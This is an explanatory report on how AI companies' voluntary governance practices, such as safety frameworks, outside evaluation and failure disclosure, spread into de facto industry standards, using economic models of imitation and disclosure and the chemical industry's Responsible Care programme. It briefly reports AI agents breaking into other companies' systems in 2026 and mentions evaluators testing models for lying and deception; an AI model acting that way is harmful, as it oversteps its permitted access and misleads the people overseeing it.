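# How AI companies' voluntary governance practices become de facto industry standards

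## What is a de facto standard, and which voluntary practices are at issue?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs the rival OpenAI, replied that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that executives of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September under which each company would work with an independent external auditor.

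No law required any of these steps. The accord creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. But a large AI company that turned away every outside reviewer would probably have found the refusal harder to explain in October 2026 than a year earlier. A de facto standard is a practice that most of an industry follows, and that others expect it to follow, although no law or formal standards body requires it.

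A body with recognised authority, such as the International Organization for Standardization, drafts a formal standard by a set procedure and publishes it as a numbered document. Companies can then claim to conform to it. A legal requirement comes from a legislature or regulator, and breaking it can bring a fine or an order. A de facto standard has no official text or enforcer. It consists of whatever the leading firms actually do, so it can shift when one of them changes its practice, and well-informed observers can disagree about whether it exists.

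The term is also narrower than industry self-regulation, in which the members of a trade write and enforce their own rules, often through an association. Firms can arrive at a de facto standard by copying one another, without ever meeting. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop industry standards, which would take them some way towards self-regulation.

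### The practices

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. That September, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as the first such policy.

Under a framework, if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI's framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares with eleven others, has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help people with only a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a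 model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Most companies that publish a framework began by choice, but California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the European Union, a 2025 code of practice guides developers on how to meet their duties under the AI Act. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' frameworks do not yet fully align with formal international standards for risk management.

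Outside evaluation covers two rather different kinds of work, and people in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely for both. In an evaluation, testers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, while others check for bad behaviour such as lying (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An audit checks a company's conduct against criteria set beforehand. For example, an auditor might check whether the developer ran the tests its framework promises, at the promised time, and acted on the results.

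The difference matters because a model may pass every test even though its developer skipped half of its own procedures, and a developer may follow a weak policy exactly and still release a dangerous model.

An auditor also needs standards to audit against, and AI auditors have little comparable to the accounting rules that financial auditors use. The accord leaves open what an auditor must test and who the auditors will be, according to the National Law Review, and Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether developers comply with their frameworks. Much of the existing outside review therefore falls between a model test and an audit. In the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to judge how fast the company's AI development was speeding up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown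 Calls* (2026) reported. METR was studying the company and not only a model, but a finding about the pace of development does not establish whether the company kept its rules.

Third-party evaluation means any such work by an outside organisation, whether it tests a model or reviews a developer's safety practices. An embedded evaluator does this work from inside the developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. It adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

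The remaining family is disclosure of model failures, which also takes two forms. A developer publishes a system card with a new model to report its tests, risks and known failures. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, as when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Outsiders can easily see when a developer launches a model without a system card, but they usually can't tell whether a developer that reports no incidents had none or kept them to itself. Counting disclosures is therefore a poor way to compare how safe two companies are.

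The three practices depend on one another. A framework gives an auditor criteria. Without outside testing, readers have to take a system card on trust, and NPR notes that these cards can give little detail about how developers reached their results.

### The actors

Frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, decide which voluntary practices to adopt and when to drop them. Outside evaluators include METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Government institutes also test models, and the best known is the UK's AI Security Institute. Legislators in California, New York, the EU and elsewhere can make voluntary practices legally binding.

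These roles overlap awkwardly. Developers choose their own reviewers, as experts pointed out in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Governments sometimes host voluntary arrangements rather than regulate. In June 2026, three months before the accord, the US president ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

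### From one firm's practice to a rule

A voluntary practice usually develops in four steps. One company, the first mover, adopts it publicly before its rivals do. Rivals then imitate it. Customers, journalists, governments and prospective employees come to expect it. In the last step, codification, a legislature, regulator or standards body writes the practice into law, regulation or a formal standard.

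Safety frameworks have gone from a voluntary practice to a legal requirement in at least one place. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and other developers followed with theirs. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, so outsiders could then ask for them. California later made publication a legal requirement in Senate Bill 53.

Amodei calls the imitation step the "race to the top". In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes it as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and letting market-like forces, working through recruits, customers and the media, spread them to the rest of the industry. He has an obvious interest in this account, and he illustrates it with an unnamed "practice X" rather than a case that others could check. A practice can also become a de facto standard without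 being a good one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the effect is real but objects that if the leader's own level of safety is "woefully inadequate", getting everyone else up to it is not much of a gain.

The steps do not always come in order. Seven firms joined the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* on one day in July 2023, creating a public expectation before some of the practices existed. First movers can also try to speed up the process by backing legislation. Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and by June 2026 Amodei was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, as The Decoder reported. His November essay lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, two months after Anthropic voluntarily adopted the practice.

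A practice can stop at any step. If nobody copies the first adopter, the attempt is soon forgotten, so the well-known cases probably overstate how often leading by example works. Companies may also sign a commitment without fulfilling it. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments. An expectation can also last for years without becoming law. According to NPR, the EU's AI Act recommends that large developers engage third-party evaluators but does not require it. The accord's signatories said only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

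### Four tests of a de facto standard

The most obvious measure is how many firms have adopted the practice, but that depends on which firms are counted. By METR's tally, twenty companies had made the Seoul promise by December 2025 and twelve had published a framework. The twelve include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developer. The accord has a similar gap. The Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing, although both companies have safety frameworks. For a practice aimed at the most capable models, adoption by the handful of firms that train them matters more than the total number of adopters.

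Then there is the question of whether firms adopt the same content or only the name. METR went through the twelve frameworks looking for nine common elements:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
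| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The remaining two elements are a policy for updates, which all twelve contain, and a timetable for evaluations, which nine contain. These figures suggest that the industry agrees on having safeguards but much less on when to stop. Companies can also differ on the elements they share. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", whereas Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Cohere's framework is largely about other dangers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Safety frameworks therefore do well on the first test but only moderately on this one.

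Whether a firm faces consequences for not following a practice is harder to establish. It might lose a contract or a recruit, or face a hostile hearing in a legislature. If a company can skip the practice and lose nothing, the practice is a common habit and not yet a standard. One small case suggests how minor the consequences can be. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a set of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to examine its Astra model before release, and SecureBio ended up with four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Evidence about these consequences will always be thin, because firms that comply seldom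 reveal what they thought would happen if they refused.

Last, a practice has to survive when it conflicts with a company's interests. Almost any company will publish a policy while its models are nowhere near the thresholds, or admit a reviewer who is unlikely to find much. Outside review becomes harder to accept when the findings touch trade secrets or embarrass the company. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks. The METR study of Anthropic provided a partial test in November. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which was awkward because the company was preparing to list its shares and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. The report was published with heavy redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's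 founders, defended them on commercial and safety grounds but accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check. The practice survived in a less useful form, though one report from one company is not much to generalise from.

### Aggressive and conservative positions

A company that adopts a practice also chooses how far to go. An aggressive position is a governance commitment that goes well beyond what rivals do and is demanding, specific and hard to withdraw. "Aggressive" here describes the commitment, not how fast the company develops AI. A conservative position stays close to what rivals already do and is undemanding, general and easy to revise.

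Anthropic has taken an aggressive position on outside evaluation in its arrangement with METR. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto the findings. Its contract lets it redact defined kinds of information before publication, and METR may publicly dispute those redactions. People outside the company would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

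Signing the accord was a modest step for at least some of the six signatories. The document is a page long and names no auditor. Eastland (2026) noted in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to independent evaluators before they signed.

Anthropic appears in both examples, so the labels apply to commitments rather than companies. The terms vary even within its evaluator programme. SecureBio, which has the lowest of three levels of access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The labels also depend on the date. No rival had a framework when Anthropic published its own in September 2023, but the law now requires large frontier developers in California to publish one.

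## Why would competitors copy a practice that no law requires?

Writing a safety framework takes staff time, and once it is published, critics can quote it against the company. Outside evaluators need access, support and answers to awkward questions. A rival that does none of this saves money and keeps its freedom to change course, so a voluntary practice will spread only if something outweighs those advantages.

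Economists and sociologists have proposed several explanations, most of them developed for other industries. They differ mainly in whether the pressure comes from a firm's own staff, its competitors, its potential customers, or the politicians who might regulate it. These groups can see different parts of what a firm does, which affects how much of the original practice a rival has to copy.

### Copying under uncertainty

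A manager who doesn't know what a good safety policy looks like can copy one that a respected competitor has published. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) called this kind of copying mimetic, and described it as one of three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. The coercive process works through pressure from organisations a firm depends on, such as a government or a large customer. The normative process works through the professions, whose members learn similar methods in training and carry them from one employer to the next.

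DiMaggio and Powell wanted to explain why organisations become more alike even when their managers try to change them for sensible reasons of their own. They argue that the pressure now comes more from the state and the professions than from market competition. In a competitive market, firms that adopted a useless practice would lose out over time. Imitation has no such check, so a practice can become universal before anyone has shown that it works.

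"The Iron Cage Revisited", a 1983 paper by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, predicts that organizations will copy one another more when their goals are ambiguous and they understand their technology poorly. Frontier AI fits that description, since nobody has an established way to measure whether a model is safe enough to release. Staff also spread practices when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers still move among a fairly small number of developers, evaluators and government institutes. Someone who has run dangerous-capability tests at one company for two years will probably expect to find them at the next, and will know how to set them up.

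Companies can't easily copy what a rival keeps private. They can read its published thresholds but can't see how many people enforce them or how often managers override them. Staff hired from the rival can fill in some of this, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow.

Professional pressure is also weaker in AI than in medicine or accounting, where a professional body can discipline or expel a member. An AI evaluator who objects to a rushed test can appeal to colleagues' opinions, but has no licence to lose or binding code to cite. Researchers moving between companies can even slow the spread of a practice. If those who care most about it all leave for the company that already has it, their old employers will face less internal pressure to adopt it.

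### The first workable template

A rival that already wants to publish a framework has to decide which dangers to cover, where to put the thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one. Copying these decisions from the first mover's framework saves design work, and a shared structure makes the two documents easier for readers to compare.

The economist Thomas Schelling described solutions of this sort in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station. The station had no great advantage as a meeting place except that each person expected the other to think of it too. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. A well-known safety framework can become a focal point for developers that never negotiate with each other, and most published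 frameworks do use capability thresholds. But METR had also promoted capability thresholds, so copying between companies may explain only part of the similarity.

A focal point helps only people who want to coordinate. Two strangers who want to meet will both go to the station, but a stranger who wants to avoid the meeting will stay away, however famous the station is. Likewise, a developer that expects to gain by having no framework will not adopt one just because a good template exists.

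The other danger is that everyone settles on a poor template and stays with it. In 1985 the economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example. Typists trained on that layout, employers bought the machines typists already knew, and the layout survived even though, in David's view, better ones were available. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) showed that an industry can't get stuck in this way if its firms have complete information and identical preferences, but that it can if their information is incomplete. The paper called this excess inertia.

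Suppose two developers use the same weak template, which is worth 2 to each of them. A better template would be worth 3 to each if both switched, but nothing to a developer that switched alone. If each knows that the other prefers the better template, one can switch and count on the other to follow. A developer that is unsure will switch only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to follow, because only then is the expected value of switching above 2. Both may therefore stay with the weak template, each wrongly believing that the other is content with it.

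Farrell and Saloner also considered how far communication could solve the problem. The regular meetings planned under the White House accord might help if the signatories use them to say what they really prefer.

Switching can also put whoever goes first at a disadvantage. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed that when an industry moves to a new standard gradually, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being temporarily incompatible with everyone else. For instance, if a developer adopted a stricter way of testing, nobody might be able to compare its results with those of its rivals for a year or two. They also describe the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which a new standard leaves users of the old one stranded. A small developer that had just built its procedures around the first template would be stranded if the leaders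 switched to another.

Some economists think their colleagues have overstated these traps. Margolis objects that economists tend to treat new technologies as unlike anything before them, and so see special problems where markets have long since solved similar ones for ordinary goods. He and his colleague Stan Liebowitz also disputed David's history of the keyboard.

Lock-in is also probably a smaller risk for a safety framework than for a technical standard, at least until laws and contracts start to refer to a particular format. A typist who learns an unusual layout can't use most keyboards, but a developer with an unusual safety framework can still train and sell models. Developers can change their frameworks, too, because the frameworks include provisions for updates.

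### When silence looks like bad news

A first mover can also put pressure on its rivals by making their silence look suspicious. If no developer publishes its safety test results, customers learn nothing from any one company's silence. Once several have published, customers may start to wonder what the others are hiding.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six. The seller anticipates these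 conclusions, so he states the true number.

The same reasoning applies step by step across an industry, in a process economists call unravelling. Suppose disclosure costs nothing and five firms have safety practices of quality 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If a firm discloses its practices, outsiders value it at its true quality. They can't tell the silent firms apart, so they value each one at the silent group's average.

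| Firms still silent | Value of a silent firm | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 5 and 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Initially, firms 5 and 4 are worth more than the average of 3, so they disclose. That lowers the average of the remaining firms to 2. Firm 3, which had nothing to gain at first, now looks worse than it is, so it discloses too. Firm 2 follows for the same reason. Firm 1 is valued at 1 whether or not it discloses, because outsiders can by then infer its value from its silence. No law requires any of the firms to disclose, and only the top two wanted to at the start.

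Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that he withholds a fact only if it is unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything.

This would strongly encourage openness if its assumptions held for AI. One assumption is that buyers can check sellers' claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with scales can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's statement that its model is safe resembles the doctor's claim. A score on a named test is more like the diamond's weight, provided that an outsider can rerun the test on the same model.

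Buyers must also be able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom notes that his model assumes, in effect, that they can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He finds that if buyers can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Sceptical buyers assume that the omitted facts are no better than the worst one reported, but they can't work out how much worse. Readers of a system card are in much the same position when a developer runs 200 tests and describes 20 of them.

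Everyone also has to agree on what counts as good news. All buyers want more apples, but a high score on a hacking test may impress a customer who wants help with security and alarm a regulator. A developer may therefore have reasons both to publish the score and to hide it.

### Why some firms still keep quiet

A developer that discloses usually has to pay for tests and legal review, and it may give away trade secrets or help people who want to misuse its model. Suppose that disclosing costs each of the five firms 1.2. Firm 5 still discloses, since it keeps 3.8 after paying and would get only 3 if all five stayed silent. The remaining four then average 2.5, so firm 4 also discloses, because it keeps 2.8. The last three average 2, and firm 3 stays silent because it would keep only 1.8 by disclosing. Firms 2 and 1 stay silent too, and outsiders value all three at 2.

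Unravelling has stopped halfway. Firm 3 loses out because its practices are decent but outsiders can't distinguish it from the worst firm in the industry. Firm 1 benefits because outsiders value it at twice its true quality. If the cost of disclosure fell to 0.4, firm 3 would disclose and firm 2 would follow. Anything that makes disclosure cheaper, such as a shared template or a ready supply of evaluators, can therefore lead previously silent firms to disclose.

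Expectations can matter as well as costs. Suppose disclosure still costs 1.2, but outsiders now expect a firm as good as firm 3 to disclose. They then assume that any silent firm is firm 1 or firm 2, and value it at 1.5. Firm 3 now does better by disclosing and keeping 1.8. So the same firms, with the same costs, can settle at either two disclosures or three, depending on what people expect. This is roughly how a de facto standard could sustain itself once customers and journalists expect firms to follow it.

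A firm may stay silent even when disclosure wouldn't help its competitors, if outsiders can't tell whether it has anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) explained why managers might withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Dye argued that investors don't know whether a manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

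Suppose the earlier example had ten firms, two at each level of quality. In each pair, one firm has tested its systems and could publish the results for free, while the other has run no tests. The tested firms of quality 5, 4 and 3 disclose. The tested firms of quality 2 and 1 stay silent, as do the five untested firms. Outsiders value a silent firm at about 2.6, the average of those seven, so the tested firm of quality 2 would lose by disclosing. Even rational, suspicious outsiders can't tell which silent firms are withholding results, because many of them really have nothing to report.

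Suppose instead that nine firms out of ten at each level have run tests. Fewer silent firms then have a good excuse, so the value of silence falls to about 1.7, and firms of quality 2 disclose as well. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model: the more likely investors are to know whether a firm has received information, the worse the news it will disclose. A rule or custom that every developer must test its models could therefore increase disclosure even if it didn't require developers to publish the results.

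The problem extends beyond finance. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* points out that people listening to a witness are often unsure of both the facts and what the witness knows, and that unravelling fails when they are unsure what the witness knows. Incident reports from AI companies raise the same difficulty, because a developer that reports nothing may have failed to notice its own incidents.

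*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a manager who discloses only sufficiently favourable news to investors who have private information of their own. In the model, public information can lead to more voluntary disclosure, which the paper describes as contrary to common intuition. If that carries over to AI, independent tests and press investigations would supply facts of their own and also lead developers to reveal more. However, the model concerns traded shares, and nobody has tested it on safety information.

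### When one firm's accident harms the rest

People who read that an AI system has caused serious harm may forget which company built it, or assume that other companies build theirs in much the same way. Businesses may then put off buying from any AI company, and legislators may propose rules for the whole industry. Management scholars call a reputation that companies share in this way a "reputation commons," by analogy with a common pasture that any one farmer can overgraze.

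A careful firm in such an industry has reason to want its rivals to be careful too. It might share its testing methods freely, publish a framework that others can adapt, or argue for a common minimum standard. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents involved both OpenAI and Anthropic, which probably made it harder to dismiss the problem as one company's bad luck.

A company may want its rivals to be careful without being willing to pay for its own safeguards. Suppose that each firm that adopts a safeguard pays 10 and reduces the industry's expected losses by 20, spread equally over five firms. If all five adopt it, each pays 10 and avoids losses of 20. But a firm that adopts it alone pays 10 and avoids only 4, while a firm that skips it when the other four adopt it pays nothing and avoids 16. Each firm therefore does best by leaving the safeguard to the others. This means a shared reputation explains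 why companies would like a standard to exist better than it explains why any of them would follow it. For companies to follow the standard, they need some way to monitor each other and penalise those that fall short.

The shared-reputation argument is also in tension with the unravelling argument. Firms share a reputation only as long as outsiders can't tell them apart, and unravelling lets outsiders do so. Once customers can recognise a careful firm, it may win business after a rival's accident, so it has less reason to help prevent one. Both pressures can exist at once because some outsiders can tell firms apart and others can't. A large corporate buyer may study system cards closely, while most voters have never heard of them.

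### Heading off stricter law

Companies fear legislation more than any other harm from a shared loss of reputation, and they sometimes act early to avoid it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this for pollution. In the model, consumers can organise and press for a law, but organising takes time and money. Firms can deter them by voluntarily cutting pollution enough that a law would add too little benefit to justify the campaign.

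Suppose a strict law would be worth 15 to the public and a campaign to pass it would cost 10. The public would come out 5 ahead, so it campaigns. If firms first voluntarily provide protection worth 6, a law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign. The public ends up with 6 instead of 5, and the firms are also better off as long as their voluntary measures cost them less than the law would have. Maxwell and colleagues note that the firms deter political action by making their opponents better off, whereas in ordinary competition an established firm deters a newcomer by making entry less rewarding.

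They also tested the idea using data on toxic chemical releases. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases more when the threat grew. This is evidence that firms respond to political pressure, although the measure is indirect. Areas where many people join conservation groups also have employees, customers and neighbours who care about pollution, and firms may have made some of the reductions for their benefit.

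The theory predicts voluntary action only when the threat of law is moderate. If a campaign cost 20 in the example above, the public would never start one and firms would have no reason to act. If a scandal cut the cost to 5, voluntary protection worth 6 would no longer prevent a campaign, since a law would still add 9. Firms are also still tempted to leave safeguards to others, because a company that adopts none benefits just as much as its rivals if Congress decides not to legislate.

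A voluntary programme may also be a sign that the threat of law was weak. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines schemes in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier work had treated these schemes as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, governments may instead fall back on them as weak tools when political opposition has made environmental taxes impossible.

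The White House accord brought its signatories a good deal of publicity and carried no threat of penalties. The companies may have signed to forestall a stricter law, or such a law may have been unlikely and the government accepted the commitments it could get. The text of the accord doesn't show which explanation is right, because that depends on what Congress would otherwise have done.

Pre-emption also fits poorly with some of what has happened in AI. Anthropic has campaigned for transparency laws, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted no law at all, though it might if it wanted a mild law instead of a harsh one. In California, voluntary safety frameworks did not prevent legislation, and may have made it easier, since legislators could point to a practice that companies had already shown to be workable. In the model's terms, the voluntary practice reduced the cost of campaigning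 for a law as well as the benefit of having one. Maxwell and colleagues' argument depends on the benefit falling by more than the cost.

Companies can have other legal reasons for acting voluntarily. Innes and Sam (2008), writing about pollution, list several that earlier researchers had proposed, including fewer inspections, less exposure to future liability, and the prospect of tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. An observer usually can't tell which of these motives a firm had just from seeing it adopt a practice.

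### Customers, insurers and employees

Some groups can press for a practice directly because a developer needs their money or labour. A bank that wants to use a model can require the developer by contract to supply a system card or an outside test report. The developer can then give the same document to other banks with almost no extra work, and rivals bidding for the same contracts will need something similar. This is close to what DiMaggio and Powell mean by coercive pressure, even though no government is involved.

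Customer pressure works less well when only two or three developers offer a good enough model, because a customer that leaves one of them has few alternatives. Kokotajlo remarked that the companies have all the bargaining power with evaluators, and this would apply to many customers too. Customers may also care about different dangers than the public does. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model leaks account details, but much less reason to ask whether it could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

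Customers who can't judge a product's safety may ask for a guarantee instead. Grossman's second model covers qualities that are too costly to describe or verify, such as how well a car is built. But anyone can see whether the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers then assume that a seller who offers less than full coverage is trying to mislead them. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for certain kinds of failure.

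Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product. With AI, it also depends on how the customer uses the model, so the developer and customer can easily dispute what caused a failure. A warranty also doesn't protect people outside the contract, and it is worth little if the losses exceed what the developer can pay.

Insurers could charge less to a developer that follows a given practice, or refuse to cover one that doesn't. Company lawyers may also push for common practices, because courts can treat industry custom as evidence of due care. But to set a sensible price, an insurer needs enough past claims to know which practices reduce losses, and no such record exists for rare and very large AI failures. The insurer may then ask for whatever documents other developers already produce, which spreads the paperwork without evidence that it reduces losses,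 or it may exclude those failures from the policy.

Employees are in some ways better placed than outsiders to hold a company to its own framework, because they can see whether it follows the framework and experienced AI researchers usually have other offers. Amodei gives recruits a prominent part in his account of the race to the top. But employees who own shares in their company may lose money if they damage its reputation, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from telling outsiders what they know. Job applicants have to rely on published documents, like other outsiders.

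### Substance and appearance

A firm can satisfy many of these pressures without changing much of what it does. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how in their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*. Sticking closely to the formal structures that outsiders expect can make an organisation inefficient, but openly putting efficiency first can lose it their support. Organisations tend to deal with this conflict by letting their actual work differ from their formal structure. For example, an AI developer might have a safety committee that meets on schedule but never delays a release.

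Imitation under uncertainty is the mechanism most likely to spread only the appearance of a practice, because imitators copy what they can see and often don't know which parts matter. Focal points spread a format, so two developers can use the same headings even if one sets a demanding threshold and the other a meaningless one. Firms that want to head off legislation do whatever legislators and voters will notice, which may be substantial if those people have expert advice and superficial if they don't.

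Disclosure leads companies to copy the substance of a practice when outsiders can verify what a company discloses and tell what it leaves out. A company with poor results then can't make itself look better with a polished system card and has to improve. Without verification, competition rewards good presentation. Staff who move between companies can also spread the substance of a practice, since they know how the work is done. So can customers and insurers, who would lose money if a safeguard turned out not to exist. An accident at one company can hurt the reputation of them all, so the industry as a whole has a reason to prevent accidents, but each company is still tempted to do only enough to avoid blame.

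AI companies seem to have copied the format of their rivals' safety frameworks more than the substance. METR's comparison suggests that the general promise of safeguards spread more widely than commitments that could force a company to give up a product, such as conditions for halting development. Even so, a company that publishes a framework mainly to look respectable gives its employees and critics a text to hold it to, which may make the next demand harder to refuse.

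## What happened in other industries when leading firms set the practice?

AI safety frameworks have existed only since 2023, too short a time to tell whether they prevent serious accidents, but some older industries have decades of records. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators each set up a common safety programme after a disaster. In banking and in software security, a company acting largely alone changed what the rest of its industry did.

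### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical trade association launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the next year. Its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, followed in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and other industries, including electricity, had based their own programmes on it.

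The American version had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes specified practices but not results. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste, but each firm set its own target and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

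King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which US factories must report their emissions. Some chemicals do far more damage per pound than others, so they gave more weight to chemicals that require an emergency response at smaller spill sizes. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

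Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than comparable firms, and they improved no faster. In the simpler statistical models members improved more slowly, but the difference stopped being significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look worse. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members, possibly because the programme had drawn critics' attention to them.

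Members nevertheless had a reason to keep the programme going. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) examined 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000, and the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. It compared each firm's return over the five days after an accident with the return expected from movements in the wider market. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the programme began.

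An accident at a member company did less damage to the rest of the industry once the programme existed, and non-members benefited as much as members. Barnett and King attribute this to better communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours and coordinated their response to emergencies, so the public learned less that was new and alarming from an accident. But Barnett and King did not measure communication directly, and their models explain only 1 to 2% of the variation in share prices. If they are right, the programme repaired the industry's shared reputation without reducing its pollution any faster.

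Later research found that membership reduced accidents but not pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Its companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%, though a second method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A company whose plant explodes loses the plant, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions, so members may have worked harder to prevent accidents because accidents cost them money.

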